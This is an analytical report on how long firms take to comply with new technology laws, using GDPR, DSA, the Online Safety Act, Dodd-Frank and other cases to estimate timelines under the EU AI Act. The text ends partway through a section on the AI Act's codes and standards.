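# How long firms take to comply with new technology rules, and what this implies for AI law

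## What is timed between a law's passing and a change in firms' conduct

Compliance lag is the time between a law's adoption and the point when the firms it covers do what it requires. For technology laws, this often takes years because legislators usually give firms a period to prepare, regulators need time to write guidance and hire staff, and firms need time to change their products. Governments have only recently begun to pass AI laws, so the record of compliance with them is short. Forecasters can use the longer record from laws on personal data, online platforms and banking to estimate how quickly AI developers will adapt to AI laws, especially the European Union's AI Act.

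### The laws and their regulators

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's law on personal data. It also binds firms outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour, according to the summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Firms must tell people how they use their data, erase it on request if they have no legitimate reason to keep it, and report breaches to a regulator. Independent national authorities enforce the law, and a firm active in several countries deals with the authority where it has its main establishment.

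The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs online intermediaries in the EU, such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU (European Commission, 2025) have the heaviest duties, which include managing the risks they create and giving researchers access to data. The Commission, the EU's executive, is the primary regulator of these services, and national authorities supervise the rest.

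The UK's Online Safety Act applies to search engines and to services where users post content or interact. The British government's explainer, *Online Safety Act*, lists their main duties as assessing and reducing the risk of illegal content, removing such content when it appears, and protecting children from harmful material. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act and can fine a firm up to £18 million or 10 percent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

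Two sets of financial rules matter most for the comparison with AI. In 2013 the Basel Committee, a body of central banks and bank supervisors, issued principles that say the largest banks must be able to compile accurate figures on their risks quickly and across the whole group. National supervisors and, in the euro area, the European Central Bank check whether they can. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to manage the risks of their computer systems and suppliers, and financial supervisors enforce it.

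The EU AI Act bans some uses of AI, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems such as those used in hiring, and places separate duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and be built into many products. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), these providers' basic duties are to keep certain documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with further obligations for the most advanced models. The Commission's AI Office alone enforces the rules on models, while national authorities oversee most AI systems. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) calls this division of enforcement a hybrid model.

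### From enactment to changed conduct

A law is enacted on the day legislators formally adopt or sign it. It usually enters into force within weeks and becomes part of the legal order, but most of its duties may not bind anyone until the application date. The transition period is the time between enactment and application.

Official sources do not always distinguish a law's entry into force from the date its duties begin to apply. The DSA entered into force on 16 November 2022, according to European Sources Online, a database on EU affairs. On a page for the general public, the Commission writes that the law entered into force "in August 2023" for the largest platforms, which is when their duties began to apply. Anyone who measures a delay from "entry into force" without checking which event the source means can be wrong by nine months.

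The power date is the day from which a regulator may investigate and fine firms under a given duty. It can fall on or close to the application date. Under the Online Safety Act, services had until 16 March 2025 to assess their risk of illegal content, and Ofcom could enforce from the next day. For general-purpose models under the AI Act, the gap was a full year. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the obligations began to apply in 2025, but that the Commission could investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines only from 2 August 2026. The Act's chapter on penalties began to apply in August 2025, except for Article 101, which covers fines for model providers (European Audiovisual Observatory, *Early application of the AI Act*). The powers to investigate and order corrective measures are in a different chapter,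 which was not given an early start (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*), so they took effect on the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026.

Enforcement powers that have taken effect also need a regulator to use them. EU member states had to name their authorities and a single point of contact under the AI Act by 2 August 2025. Marcelin notes that in March 2026 the Commission's list of contact points had entries for eight of the 27 member states.

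The next event is the first investigation, which is hard to date because regulators usually approach firms well before they open a formal case. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the European Parliament that the Commission had sent platforms requests for information, ordered them to retain data and held "regulatory dialogues" with them, alongside its formal DSA proceedings (Virkkunen, *Parliamentary question*, 2025). The AI Office also relied mainly on technical compliance dialogues with companies in the year before its powers began, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. A firm may therefore change its conduct under pressure from a regulator without any case appearing in the public record.

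*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the formal steps for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. The European Commission may use its investigative powers before it opens proceedings, and in urgent cases it may keep a model off the market at that stage. If it opens proceedings and believes that a provider has broken the rules, it sends the provider preliminary findings, which provisionally state the breach. The provider can then see the Commission's file and has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages. The Commission can decide on a fine only after that.

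The regulation sets no limit on the time between opening a case and deciding it. It has a five-year limitation period, but for continuing conduct that period starts only when the conduct stops. Every investigative step, even a simple request for documents, restarts the period, up to a ceiling of ten years that court proceedings can extend. The legal text therefore gives very little indication of how long a case will take.

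Parts of the same case can move through these steps at different times. The European Commission's (2024) first preliminary findings under the DSA, against the social network X, covered three subjects, while the investigation continued on others. Some cases never reach a finding of breach, because the firm offers commitments and the regulator makes them binding. A firm can appeal a fine. Under the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, for example, the EU's Court of Justice may cancel, reduce or increase a fine that the AI Office imposes on the operator of an AI system.

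The last event to consider is the change in a firm's conduct, which can come before the law's application date, during an investigation, after a lost appeal or not at all.

### One firm, several answers

The question of when a firm complied has no single answer. Suppose a law requires online services to delete users' photographs within 30 days of a request. Halden, an imaginary photo-sharing firm, publishes a deletion policy and a request form shortly before the deadline for complying with the law. But its backup servers keep copies, and the firm fixes this only after a regulator investigates.

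| Date | Event | Months from application date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2020 | Enactment | −24 |
| 21 March 2020 | Entry into force | −23 |
| 15 February 2022 | Halden publishes its policy and request form | −0.5 |
| 1 March 2022 | Application date | 0 |
| 1 March 2023 | Power date | 12 |
| 1 September 2023 | Regulator opens an investigation | 18 |
| 1 September 2024 | Regulator sends preliminary findings | 30 |
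| 1 December 2024 | Halden's new system deletes the backups too | 33 |
| 1 June 2025 | Regulator issues a decision and a fine | 39 |
| 1 June 2027 | Court rejects Halden's appeal | 63 |

In a survey that asked whether firms had a deletion policy, Halden would appear to have complied two weeks before the deadline. But users' photographs stayed on its backup servers until 33 months after the deadline, or 57 months after enactment. Published decisions established a breach 39 months after the deadline, and that finding could still be challenged until 63 months after the deadline. By then, Halden had been deleting photographs properly for two and a half years.

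Enforcement lag separately measures the regulator's own speed, starting from the power date. The regulator opened the case six months after that date and issued the fine 27 months after it. Counting from the application date would include a year in which the regulator had no power to act.

### Formal and working compliance, and how to measure them

A firm reaches formal compliance when the required document, notice or function exists, and working compliance when its systems and conduct achieve the rule's purpose. Halden reached formal compliance in February 2022 and working compliance in December 2024. The first is much easier to observe from outside, and most available figures are closer to measuring formal than working compliance.

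The cheapest way to measure either is to ask firms. Many studies do so, and a handbook chapter, *Validity Concerns about Self-Reported Surveys on Rule Compliance* (2021), describes how the answers can mislead. Surveys will usually overstate compliance, because respondents have reasons to present their firm well, they may not know what its engineers have built, and firms that have done nothing are probably less inclined to answer. But a firm that has studied a law closely may report gaps that a careless firm does not know it has, so a survey can make the more careful firm look less compliant.

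Firms' internal records also tend to overstate compliance, because companies are more likely to record how many compliance trainings they held, or how much they spent, than how often they broke the rules, according to a 2021 post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog. An auditor can test a system as well as read the policy that describes it, but many audits cover only the paperwork, and those tend to overstate compliance too. Drawing on interviews with engineers, privacy professionals and vendors' executives, Waldman (2020) argues in *Privacy Law's False Promise* that trainings, audits and paper trails had taken the place of actual privacy protection. If so, a clean audit may show only that a firm has produced what auditors look for.

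Automated checks don't rely on what firms say about themselves. The best-developed ones examine cookie banners, the notices through which websites ask permission to track visitors. In *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) replayed archived copies of 11,364 European websites from 25 points in time and used software to look for a button to reject tracking. When the software classified a banner as lacking the button, it was right 91.5 percent of the time, but it detected only 65.2 percent of the banners that lacked one.

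Such error rates can greatly distort estimates of compliance. Suppose 700 of 1,000 banners have no reject button. The software would correctly flag about 456 of them and wrongly flag about 42 of the other 300. A researcher who counted the rest as compliant would report a compliance rate of about 50 percent, when the true rate is 30 percent.

A steady error of this kind distorts the level more than the trend, so Dimova and colleagues consider their data suitable for long-term comparisons. But among websites using known banner suppliers, the share of banners the method missed rose from about 41 percent in 2018 to nearly 50 percent in 2024. The visitor's apparent location also affects detection. In a test on 500 websites, the software detected about 74 percent of the banners when it connected from the EU and 65 percent when it connected from the United States. *Using Salient Object Detection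 to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) found 115 websites that removed their banner for some visitors, 64 of which showed EU visitors a fully compliant one. A check from the wrong place can thus miss compliance. The presence of a reject button also does not establish that tracking stops when someone clicks it.

Regulators' findings are the most authoritative evidence about a single firm, but they are among the least representative of firms in general. They leave out undetected breaches, which criminologists call the "dark figure" of crime. The Blue Sky post points out that businesses are unlikely to report their most serious offences, and that victims often do not know they are victims. Treating every firm without a finding against it as compliant therefore overstates compliance. Treating the firms under investigation as typical understates it, because regulators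 choose firms they suspect. Findings also come late. Virkkunen, for example, declined to comment on the findings of open DSA investigations because they were still confidential.

### Base rates

A base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened in comparable past cases, and those cases are called the reference class. Suppose two of ten comparable laws led to a fine within 18 months of the regulator gaining the power to impose one. A forecaster asked about an eleventh law would start near 20 percent, then adjust for anything unusual about it, such as a regulator with a larger staff or a firm that openly refuses to cooperate.

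Measuring how long past cases took is useful for forecasting under the AI Act because the Act itself sets few of the durations that matter. The Commission's powers over model providers date only from August 2026, and the first months of their use are too few to show how long a contested case takes. Without past cases, a forecaster can rely on little except official announcements and recent news.

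The difficulty is choosing which area of regulation to compare with AI law. The DSA most closely resembles the AI Act's regime for models, since the Commission enforces both and must send preliminary findings under both. But few DSA cases have finished, and for the rest we know only a minimum duration. There are far more GDPR cases, but they come from national authorities that differ in budget and procedure and have to cooperate across borders. Banking shows how long large firms take to rebuild complicated systems, but banks, unlike AI developers so far, deal with their supervisors continuously.

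When a delay measured under one law is used to forecast another, both delays also have to start from the same kind of event. GDPR authorities could fine firms as soon as the law began to apply, in May 2018, so the delay before the first fine is the same whether it is counted from the date the law applied or the date fines became possible. For general-purpose AI models, the rules apply from August 2025 but fines are possible only from August 2026. A forecaster who adds the GDPR delay to the August 2025 date will therefore predict the first fine a year too early.

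## Time the law itself allows: transition periods, exemptions for existing products and postponements

Legislators choose part of the delay between a law's enactment and firms' compliance. They set the date when the duties begin, may exempt products already on sale, and sometimes postpone the date as it approaches. A firm that uses all of this time has not broken the law, so forecasters should count the permitted time separately from any further delay.

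### Transition periods

The periods in the table run from the day a law was signed, or received Royal Assent in the UK, and are rounded to the nearest month. Where legislators postponed a date, the table shows the new one, and the last column shows how many months they added. MiFID II is the EU's 2014 law on securities markets, and DORA is the Digital Operational Resilience Act.

| Law and duty | Enactment | Application date | Power date | Months from enactment to application | Months from application to powers | Months added |
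|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | 27 Apr 2016 | 25 May 2018 | 25 May 2018 | 25 | 0 | – |
| DSA, first group of largest services | 19 Oct 2022 | 25 Aug 2023 | 25 Aug 2023 | 10 | 0 | – |
| DSA, other services | 19 Oct 2022 | 17 Feb 2024 | 17 Feb 2024 | 16 | 0 | – |
| Online Safety Act, illegal content | 26 Oct 2023 | 17 Mar 2025 | 17 Mar 2025 | 17 | 0 | – |
| Online Safety Act, protection of children | 26 Oct 2023 | 25 Jul 2025 | 25 Jul 2025 | 21 | 0 | – |
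| DORA | 14 Dec 2022 | 17 Jan 2025 | 17 Jan 2025 | 25 | 0 | – |
| MiFID II | 15 May 2014 | 3 Jan 2018 | 3 Jan 2018 | 44 | 0 | 12 |
| AI Act, original bans | 13 Jun 2024 | 2 Feb 2025 | 2 Aug 2026 | 8 | 18 | – |
| AI Act, models marketed since 2 Aug 2025 | 13 Jun 2024 | 2 Aug 2025 | 2 Aug 2026 | 14 | 12 | – |
| AI Act, models marketed earlier | 13 Jun 2024 | 2 Aug 2027 | 2 Aug 2027 | 38 | 0 | – |
| AI Act, transparency to users | 13 Jun 2024 | 2 Aug 2026 | 2 Aug 2026 | 26 | 0 | – |
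| AI Act, marking of AI content by existing systems | 13 Jun 2024 | 2 Dec 2026 | 2 Dec 2026 | 30 | 0 | 4 |
| AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring | 13 Jun 2024 | 2 Dec 2027 | 2 Dec 2027 | 42 | 0 | 16 |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products | 13 Jun 2024 | 2 Aug 2028 | 2 Aug 2028 | 50 | 0 | 12 |
| AI Act, bans added in 2026 | 8 Jul 2026 | 2 Dec 2026 | 2 Dec 2026 | 5 | 0 | – |

Some laws start all at once, after about two years. The GDPR is dated 27 April 2016 and applies from 25 May 2018, according to the copy published by CNPD, Luxembourg's data protection authority. EU Monitor's *Regulation 2022/2554* (2022) gives almost the same interval for DORA. The UK introduced its online safety duties in two steps, starting with illegal content and adding the protection of children four months later, according to the government's page on the *Online Safety Act*.

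The DSA, dated 19 October 2022 (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825*, 2022), gave the largest services less time to comply than the rest. Their duties began four months after the Commission notified them that they counted as very large, if that was earlier than the general start date of 17 February 2024 (Article 92, in Prighter, *Chapter 5 (Art. 89 — 93)*). The Commission announced the first 19 such services on 25 April 2023 (European Commission, *Digital Services Act*, 2023), so their deadline was 25 August (Bird & Bird, 2023). In those four months they had to adapt their systems, set up an independent compliance function and submit a first risk assessment. The law's preamble justifies the shorter period by the scale of the risks and by these firms' capacity to act (reproduced by Hannes Snellman).

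The Commission had most of its legal tools for supervising the largest services in November 2022, nine months before those services had to comply. The AI Act instead imposed duties before the powers to enforce them took effect, and it staggered those duties, beginning with the bans on certain uses. The European Commission dates enforcement of the bans from 2 August 2026, and the table uses that date, but it was unclear whether regulators could enforce them earlier. The Act's general provisions on fines applied from August 2025 and left member states to write their own penalty rules. DLA Piper's *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (2025) pointed out that, without national measures, it was not clear that regulators could enforce the fines at all. In a country that had already passed such measures, regulators may have been able to enforce the bans from August 2025.

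### The split for general-purpose models

The compliance deadline for a general-purpose model depends on when its provider first put it on the EU market. Suppose a developer released one model there in July 2025 and another in September 2025. The September model has needed documentation, a copyright policy and a training summary since its release. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to fine the developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for failing to produce them. The developer has until 2 August 2027 to meet the same requirements for the July model.

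In December 2026, the same firm can face fines over one model and still have eight months to bring another into compliance. Wilson Sonsini (2026) advise providers to work out which of their models the duties already cover and to record why. This may be difficult for a model that its developer keeps updating, because Article 111 of the Act, which contains the extra two years, has no test for when a revised version of an older model becomes a new one. The amendments of July 2026 left all three dates for models unchanged.

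The extra time probably matters less for models than its length suggests, because developers replace their leading models often. By August 2027, many of the models it covers will have few users. Until then, any count of compliant models has to exclude the older ones, or models that are lawfully using the extra time will be counted as breaking the rules.

### Exemptions for existing products

The GDPR gave existing data processing no lasting exemption. GDPR.eu's *Recital 171 Repeal of Directive 95/46/EC and transitional provisions* explains that firms had to bring such processing into line within the two-year period. They could keep relying on consent collected under the old rules if it met the new conditions. Cadwalader's *DORA Now in Force in the EU* (2025) reports that DORA took effect without any transitional provision.

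The AI Act gives providers of older general-purpose models a later deadline, but it sets no deadline for most operators of older high-risk systems. The high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the rules take effect. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* sets out two main exceptions. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, and AI components of certain large EU databases must comply by the end of that year. The Act's bans apply to systems of any age.

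The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, spells out how far the exemption for existing products extends. A firm that lawfully sold at least one unit before the cut-off may keep selling the same type and model without further certification as long as the design stays the same. A medical device with a fixed design could therefore stay outside the rules for as long as it is sold. Hiring software that its maker rebuilds every year would probably lose the exemption quickly, though much depends on what regulators treat as a significant change.

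The Omnibus also gave a short grace period to systems that generate text, images, audio or video. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to mark such output in a form that machines can detect. Providers whose systems were already on the market by then had until 2 December to comply. The other transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot, had no grace period.

### How legislators move a deadline

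An application date written into a law holds until another law changes it, so the legislature has to pass any postponement before that date arrives. Regulators can also keep the date and delay enforcement, as European banking supervisors did with rules on authenticating online payments.

MiFID II was due to apply on 3 January 2017. The EU's securities regulator, ESMA, told the European Commission that neither it nor national supervisors would be ready, because of problems collecting the trading data the rules required. The amending text on EUR-Lex records ESMA's estimate that specifying, building, testing and deploying the systems would take until January 2018, provided that the technical rules were settled by June 2016. Legislators postponed the whole framework, including the parts that did not need the data. They also gave member states an extra year, until July 2017, to write the directive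 into national law, according to a European Parliament summary.

The AI Act's postponement came much closer to the deadline. Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)* preserves the original timetable, under which most high-risk duties were to begin on 2 August 2026 and those for AI in regulated products a year later. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025 and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. For the eight months in between, firms had to decide how much to spend on meeting a deadline that would probably move. The European Union said it made the change mainly because technical standards and the national authorities were late. The new dates are fixed, so if either is late again, legislators will have to pass another amendment to move them.

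Colorado repeatedly delayed its AI Act, then repealed it before it took effect. The act, signed in May 2024, covered the use of AI in important decisions about people, such as those on jobs and housing. Lowenstein Sandler report that its start date moved from February 2026 to 30 June 2026. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster (2026) describe the replacement as lighter, with fewer obligations for developers and for firms that use AI. It covers decisions made from January 2027 onwards, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), so it seems to apply to existing software as well as new.

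Even that date was uncertain when the governor signed the law. Davis Wright Tremaine warned that a lawsuit by the AI developer xAI could delay it. LawFuel (2026), writing while other bills from the same session awaited signature, reported that enforcement depended on rules from the state's attorney general and that a court stay was delaying those rules. Enforcement could therefore begin well after January.

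International banking standards can be delayed both by the committee that sets them and by the jurisdictions that put them into law. In December 2017 the Basel Committee completed the Basel III capital rules, which govern how much of their own funds banks must hold against losses. The rules were due to start in January 2022, but the committee postponed them to January 2023 when the pandemic began. The committee cannot make law, so each jurisdiction sets its own timetable. The EU applied most of the package only from January 2025.

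### How often deadlines move

Legislators postponed four of the 15 dates in the table. Ten others arrived on schedule, and the August 2027 date for older models is still ahead. Excluding that date, legislators postponed four of 14, or 29 percent.

This figure is very weak evidence. A single amendment produced three of the four postponements, so they are one event. It is also doubtful whether the two British dates count as deadlines that were kept, because the Online Safety Act set no calendar date for these duties, which began only once Ofcom's codes were ready. Counting laws instead of dates, two of the six had postponements. With so few cases, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 4 to 78 percent.

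Even that interval assumes that the six laws are a random sample, which they are not. MiFID II is a familiar example partly because it was delayed, and without it the count falls to one in five. Adding Colorado and Basel III would raise the count to four in eight, but this section includes both because they were delayed. For a large technology law that has not yet begun to apply, a forecaster could reasonably start with a chance of delay near one in three, and should revise it substantially on specific news, such as a regulator's statement that it will not be ready.

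The starting figure should be much lower for duties that already bind firms, because none of these postponements suspended a duty after it had begun to apply. Legislators can still ease such a duty without changing its date. Since February 2025 the AI Act had required firms to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. The Omnibus replaced this with a duty to take measures to support that understanding, and added that firms need not guarantee any particular level. The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* states that the Omnibus rolled back nothing already in force, which is true of the dates but not quite of the content.

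### Whether postponement rewards firms that waited

The case for postponing a rule is strongest when nobody could have complied on time. Under MiFID II, an investment firm could have finished its own systems and still had no working regulator's system to report to. The case for postponing the AI Act is less clear-cut, because firms could have begun assessing their systems before the standards were finished. But they would have risked paying twice, first to meet their own reading of the law and again to meet the standards once they appeared. The European Union concluded that keeping the August 2026 date risked raising costs significantly and without justification.

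Opponents of postponement argue that it gives firms and their lobbyists time to attack the law itself. In the European Parliament (2016), one member accepted the reasons for delaying MiFID II but complained that the finance lobby, supported by Conservative members and national governments, had tried to use the delay to reopen the law's content. This is one politician's account, and the technical problems behind the delay were real. Colorado is better evidence. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) recounts failed attempts to amend the law in 2025, before the 2026 bill repealed significant parts of it. A firm that had ignored the original law would have saved the whole cost of preparing for the duties that the legislature then dropped.

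The AI Act's exemption for existing products gives firms another reason to wait. Suppose one maker of software that ranks job applicants spends 2025 and early 2026 preparing for the August 2026 deadline, while another does nothing. In July 2026 the Omnibus gives the second firm 16 more months to comply. Because the Omnibus also moves the exemption's cut-off along with the deadline, the firm can launch a new product in November 2027 and keep selling it outside the high-risk rules, as long as the design does not change significantly. Under the original text, a hiring product launched that late would have had to comply from the start. For AI in regulated products, the Omnibus moved the cut-off by two years, from August 2026 to August 2028, but the deadline by only one.

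## Waiting for codes, templates and standards

A firm that wants to prepare during its transition period may not yet know what it has to build. Legislators often write a duty in general terms and leave the details to secondary rules, such as codes, guidance, templates and technical standards. The Online Safety Act, for example, requires pornography sites to use age checks that are "highly effective" at identifying children, but it left Ofcom to settle in guidance whether a credit card check is good enough. According to Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), the guidance names seven methods that can be highly effective, including credit card checks and software that estimates age from a user's face. It rules out simply asking users their age.

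Until codes, templates and standards are final, a firm can wait, build what it expects them to require, or lobby to change the drafts. How much a delay affects the firm depends on how legislators set the start date. The main duties under the Online Safety Act began only after Ofcom had finished its codes, so a late code would have moved the deadline too. The AI Act has fixed dates, so each week of delay in a code or template left firms a week less to use it. The Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform law of 2010, set deadlines for regulators to write rules, and firms often had nothing specific to comply with until those rules were written.

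### How the Online Safety Act took effect

The Online Safety Act received Royal Assent on 26 October 2023. Ofcom consulted on illegal content the following month, on guidance for pornography sites in December, and on protecting children in May 2024, according to HSF Kramer's *Ofcom publishes update regarding Online Safety Act implementation*. The consultation on illegal content closed on 23 February 2024, and Ofcom published the final codes on 16 December (HSF Kramer's *Online Safety Act Ofcom publishes Illegal Harms Codes of Practice*), about a year after firms got the draft.

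Services then had three months to assess their risks while the codes went through Parliament, and the duties took effect on 17 March 2025. Taylor Wessing's *Illegal harms safety duties under UK's Online Safety Act* (2024) notes that services could either adopt the measures in the codes or use other effective ones. A firm could rely on systems it had built before the codes appeared, but would have to defend them if Ofcom disagreed that they were effective. The codes on protecting children followed on 24 April 2025, and the duties they covered began on 25 July.

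Age checks for pornography had a different timetable. Sites that publish their own pornography got their guidance in January 2025, the same month their duties took effect, and Ofcom opened an *Enforcement Programme to protect children from encountering pornographic content* (2025) on 16 January. Sites where users upload the material had until 25 July. Ofcom also told them in January which methods it would accept, so they had about six months to choose and install one.

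These were only the first versions of the rules. In October 2024 Ofcom delayed its register of services that will have additional duties (Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety Act 2023* (2024)). In September 2025 it was still planning to collect information for a consultation on those duties (Ofcom's *Online safety industry bulletin September 2025* (2025)). In November 2026, three years after Royal Assent, it announced stricter rules on child sexual abuse material in *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026). Services that fully met the 2025 codes will therefore have more work to do.

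### Age checks on pornography sites

The largest pornography sites added age checks close to the deadline. Ofcom (2025) announced on 26 June that Pornhub and other major providers had agreed to introduce them by 25 July. Six weeks after the deadline, the ten most popular sites in the UK all had checks, as did hundreds of smaller ones.

Many other popular sites took longer. Ofcom found that 41 of the 100 most popular had age checks in August 2025 and 64 had them in June 2026. It had put the figure at more than half in December 2025, according to MLex's *Tech platforms' online safety risk mitigation examined in UK watchdog's report* (2025). Of the 36 sites without checks in June 2026, ten blocked visitors from the UK and 26 still showed them pornography. Blocking is a lawful way to avoid the duty, so the compliance rate depends on how those ten sites are counted. It was 64 percent if they count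 as failures, 71 percent if they are left out and 74 percent if they count as compliant.

The number of top-100 sites with checks has fallen steadily since January 2026. This number can fall even if no site removes its checks, because the list ranks sites by popularity and a site without checks that gains visitors can push out a site that has them. Ofcom avoided this problem in a separate analysis of 226 sites, which it grouped by their traffic before the deadline. In April 2026, about 90 percent of the busier sites had checks, compared with 25 percent or fewer of those with little traffic.

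Compliance is probably much lower across the whole sector than in the top 100, which makes up only about 0.5 percent of the adult sites the Act is likely to cover. Compliance looks higher when sites are weighted by their visitors. In BBC News' *Pornhub says UK visitors down 77% since age checks came in*, Ofcom said that more than three quarters of daily traffic to the top 100 went to sites with checks. A compliance forecast should therefore specify whether it refers to a share of firms or of users.

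The Washington Post examined 90 of the largest sites in August 2025 and found only 14 without an age check, according to Techdirt's *UK Age Verification Data Confirms What Critics Always Predicted* (2025). That means 84 percent had checks, about twice the rate Ofcom found for the same month. The two may have used different lists of sites or counted different things as a check. The early level of compliance is therefore uncertain, but Ofcom's repeated counts are still useful for the trend.

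*X-rated Compliance Theater* (Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari, 2026) reports checks on 69 of 154 sites, or 45 percent, when visited from the UK. The list was drawn from the 100 most visited adult sites in each of four countries, so it includes sites with few British visitors, and the figure is not directly comparable with Ofcom's.

### Evasion and withdrawal

Ofcom followed 58 sites and estimated that daily visits fell sharply at those that introduced age checks in July 2025. Of the 17 that never introduced them, ten gained traffic, and one went from nearly 10,000 daily visitors to about 25,000. Techdirt reported that some sites told visitors how to get around the checks. *Age verification has changed the way adults are watching porn* (2026), a poll published by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, found that 45 percent of British pornography users had visited sites that did not comply.

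Several small, high-risk services instead blocked British visitors or closed after Ofcom contacted them, according to the regulator's December bulletin (Ofcom, 2025). Others added checks or blocked the UK only after Ofcom had opened an investigation, so the later counts reflect enforcement as well as the time firms needed.

Pornhub has been through several of these stages. It introduced age checks in July 2025, later reported a 77 percent fall in UK visitors, and stopped accepting new UK users in February 2026. In September, Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into whether its owner, Aylo, had met its duty to keep children away from pornography. A survey in August 2025 would have counted Pornhub as compliant, but Ofcom was still not satisfied a year later.

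### What larger services built

Social media firms had more room to interpret the rules, because most of them admit both adults and children. Of the nine services Ofcom examined, five asked for an age check when a user tried to open adult material. The other four relied first on software that each had developed to infer a user's age from activity on the service.

In April 2025 Ofcom had declined to put this method on its list because it had too little evidence that it worked. The list is not exhaustive, so using the method is not automatically a breach. But in July 2026 Ofcom told firms using it to switch to a listed method or prove that theirs was highly effective, and it opened an investigation into TikTok (*Age checks helping make online experiences safer for UK children* (2026)). A year after the deadline, Ofcom and some of the largest firms still disagreed about what the duty required.

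Final guidance did not remove the smaller gaps either. Four of the five services that used adult-content checks estimated age from users' faces without a "challenge age". A challenge age triggers a second check for anyone who looks close to 18, and Ofcom recommends one because the software is most likely to make mistakes near the age limit. Ofcom also had to clarify where pornography sites should place their checks, and in January 2026 it published its concerns about sites that let visitors start a video before asking their age. By April none of the 19 pornography services it examined did this, possibly in response.

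Firms' risk assessments had similar weaknesses. Ofcom collected 104 of them in 2025 and found notable problems in how firms had conducted them. The services had formally complied, in that the documents existed, but some had not considered every kind of harm or had little evidence for their conclusions.

There is less evidence that compliance is working. The 32 services in Ofcom's sample completed more than 69 million age checks in the second half of 2025, up from 3 million in the first half. Yet this increase had not produced a visible fall in children's reported exposure to harmful content within four months. In a survey in late 2025, 73 percent of children aged 11 to 17 recalled seeing such content in the previous four weeks, compared with 70 percent that spring. This does not show that the checks failed, because the survey relied on children's memories and content moderation also affects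 what they see.

### Missed deadlines under Dodd-Frank

Dodd-Frank is a useful case because the law firm Davis Polk counted the law's unfinished rules for years. Congress set many of the deadlines for the law's first anniversary, in July 2011. Just before that date, the firm projected that regulators would have missed 131 deadlines, 105 of them in the preceding three weeks (InvestmentNews' *Missed Dodd-Frank deadlines pile up on eve of anniversary* (2011)). That total includes studies as well as rules, whereas the table covers only rules.

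| Date | Rule deadlines passed | Still without a final rule | Share | Share of all required rules finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2011 | 200 | 149 | 74.5% | – |
| July 2012 | 221 | 136 | 61.5% | 30.9% |
| July 2013 | 279 | 172 | 61.6% | 39.7% |
| July 2014 | 280 | 127 | 45.4% | 52.3% |
| July 2016 | 271 | 61 | 22.5% | 70.3% |

These figures show how many rules were overdue on each date, not how often regulators missed deadlines. Davis Polk counted a deadline as missed only while the rule remained unfinished, so a rule finished two years late then counted as "met". ThinkAdvisor's *Dodd-Frank Progress Report on Law's Key Elements* (2012) gives figures for the end of 2011. By the time of Davis Polk's *Dodd-Frank Two-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2012), 21 more deadlines had passed, but the number counted as missed had fallen by 13, so regulators must have finished at least 13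 overdue rules. The share of rules that were late is therefore higher than the later rows suggest.

The last column gives a better idea of the wait. Davis Polk's *Dodd-Frank Three-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2013) found that regulators had finished about 40 percent of the required rules. Its *Dodd-Frank Four-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2014) put the share just above half, so the typical rule took nearly four years. The firm's *Dodd-Frank Progress Report* (2016) found that almost 30 percent were still unfinished after six years.

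Regulators finished their Dodd-Frank rules at very different rates, which a single average for "regulatory delay" would hide. By July 2014 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees derivatives markets, had finished 50 of its 60 rules, while the Securities and Exchange Commission had finished 42 of 95 (Fortune's *Four years on, Dodd-Frank is still unfinished* (2014)).

The Volcker Rule, which bars banks from most trading on their own account, shows how a late rule can shorten the time firms have to prepare. Regulators adopted the final rule on 10 December 2013, more than two years after it was due, and the Federal Reserve gave banks an extra year, until 21 July 2015, to conform. Even with that extension, banks had about 19 months to prepare from the final rule's adoption. If regulators had finished on time, in October 2011, banks would have had about 33 months before the original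 deadline of July 2014.

### The AI Act's code, template and standards

Late instructions left firms little time to prepare for the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. The Act called for codes of practice to be ready by 2 May 2025, but the code for these models appeared on 10 July. The template for summarising training content followed on 24 July, and the duties began on 2 August.

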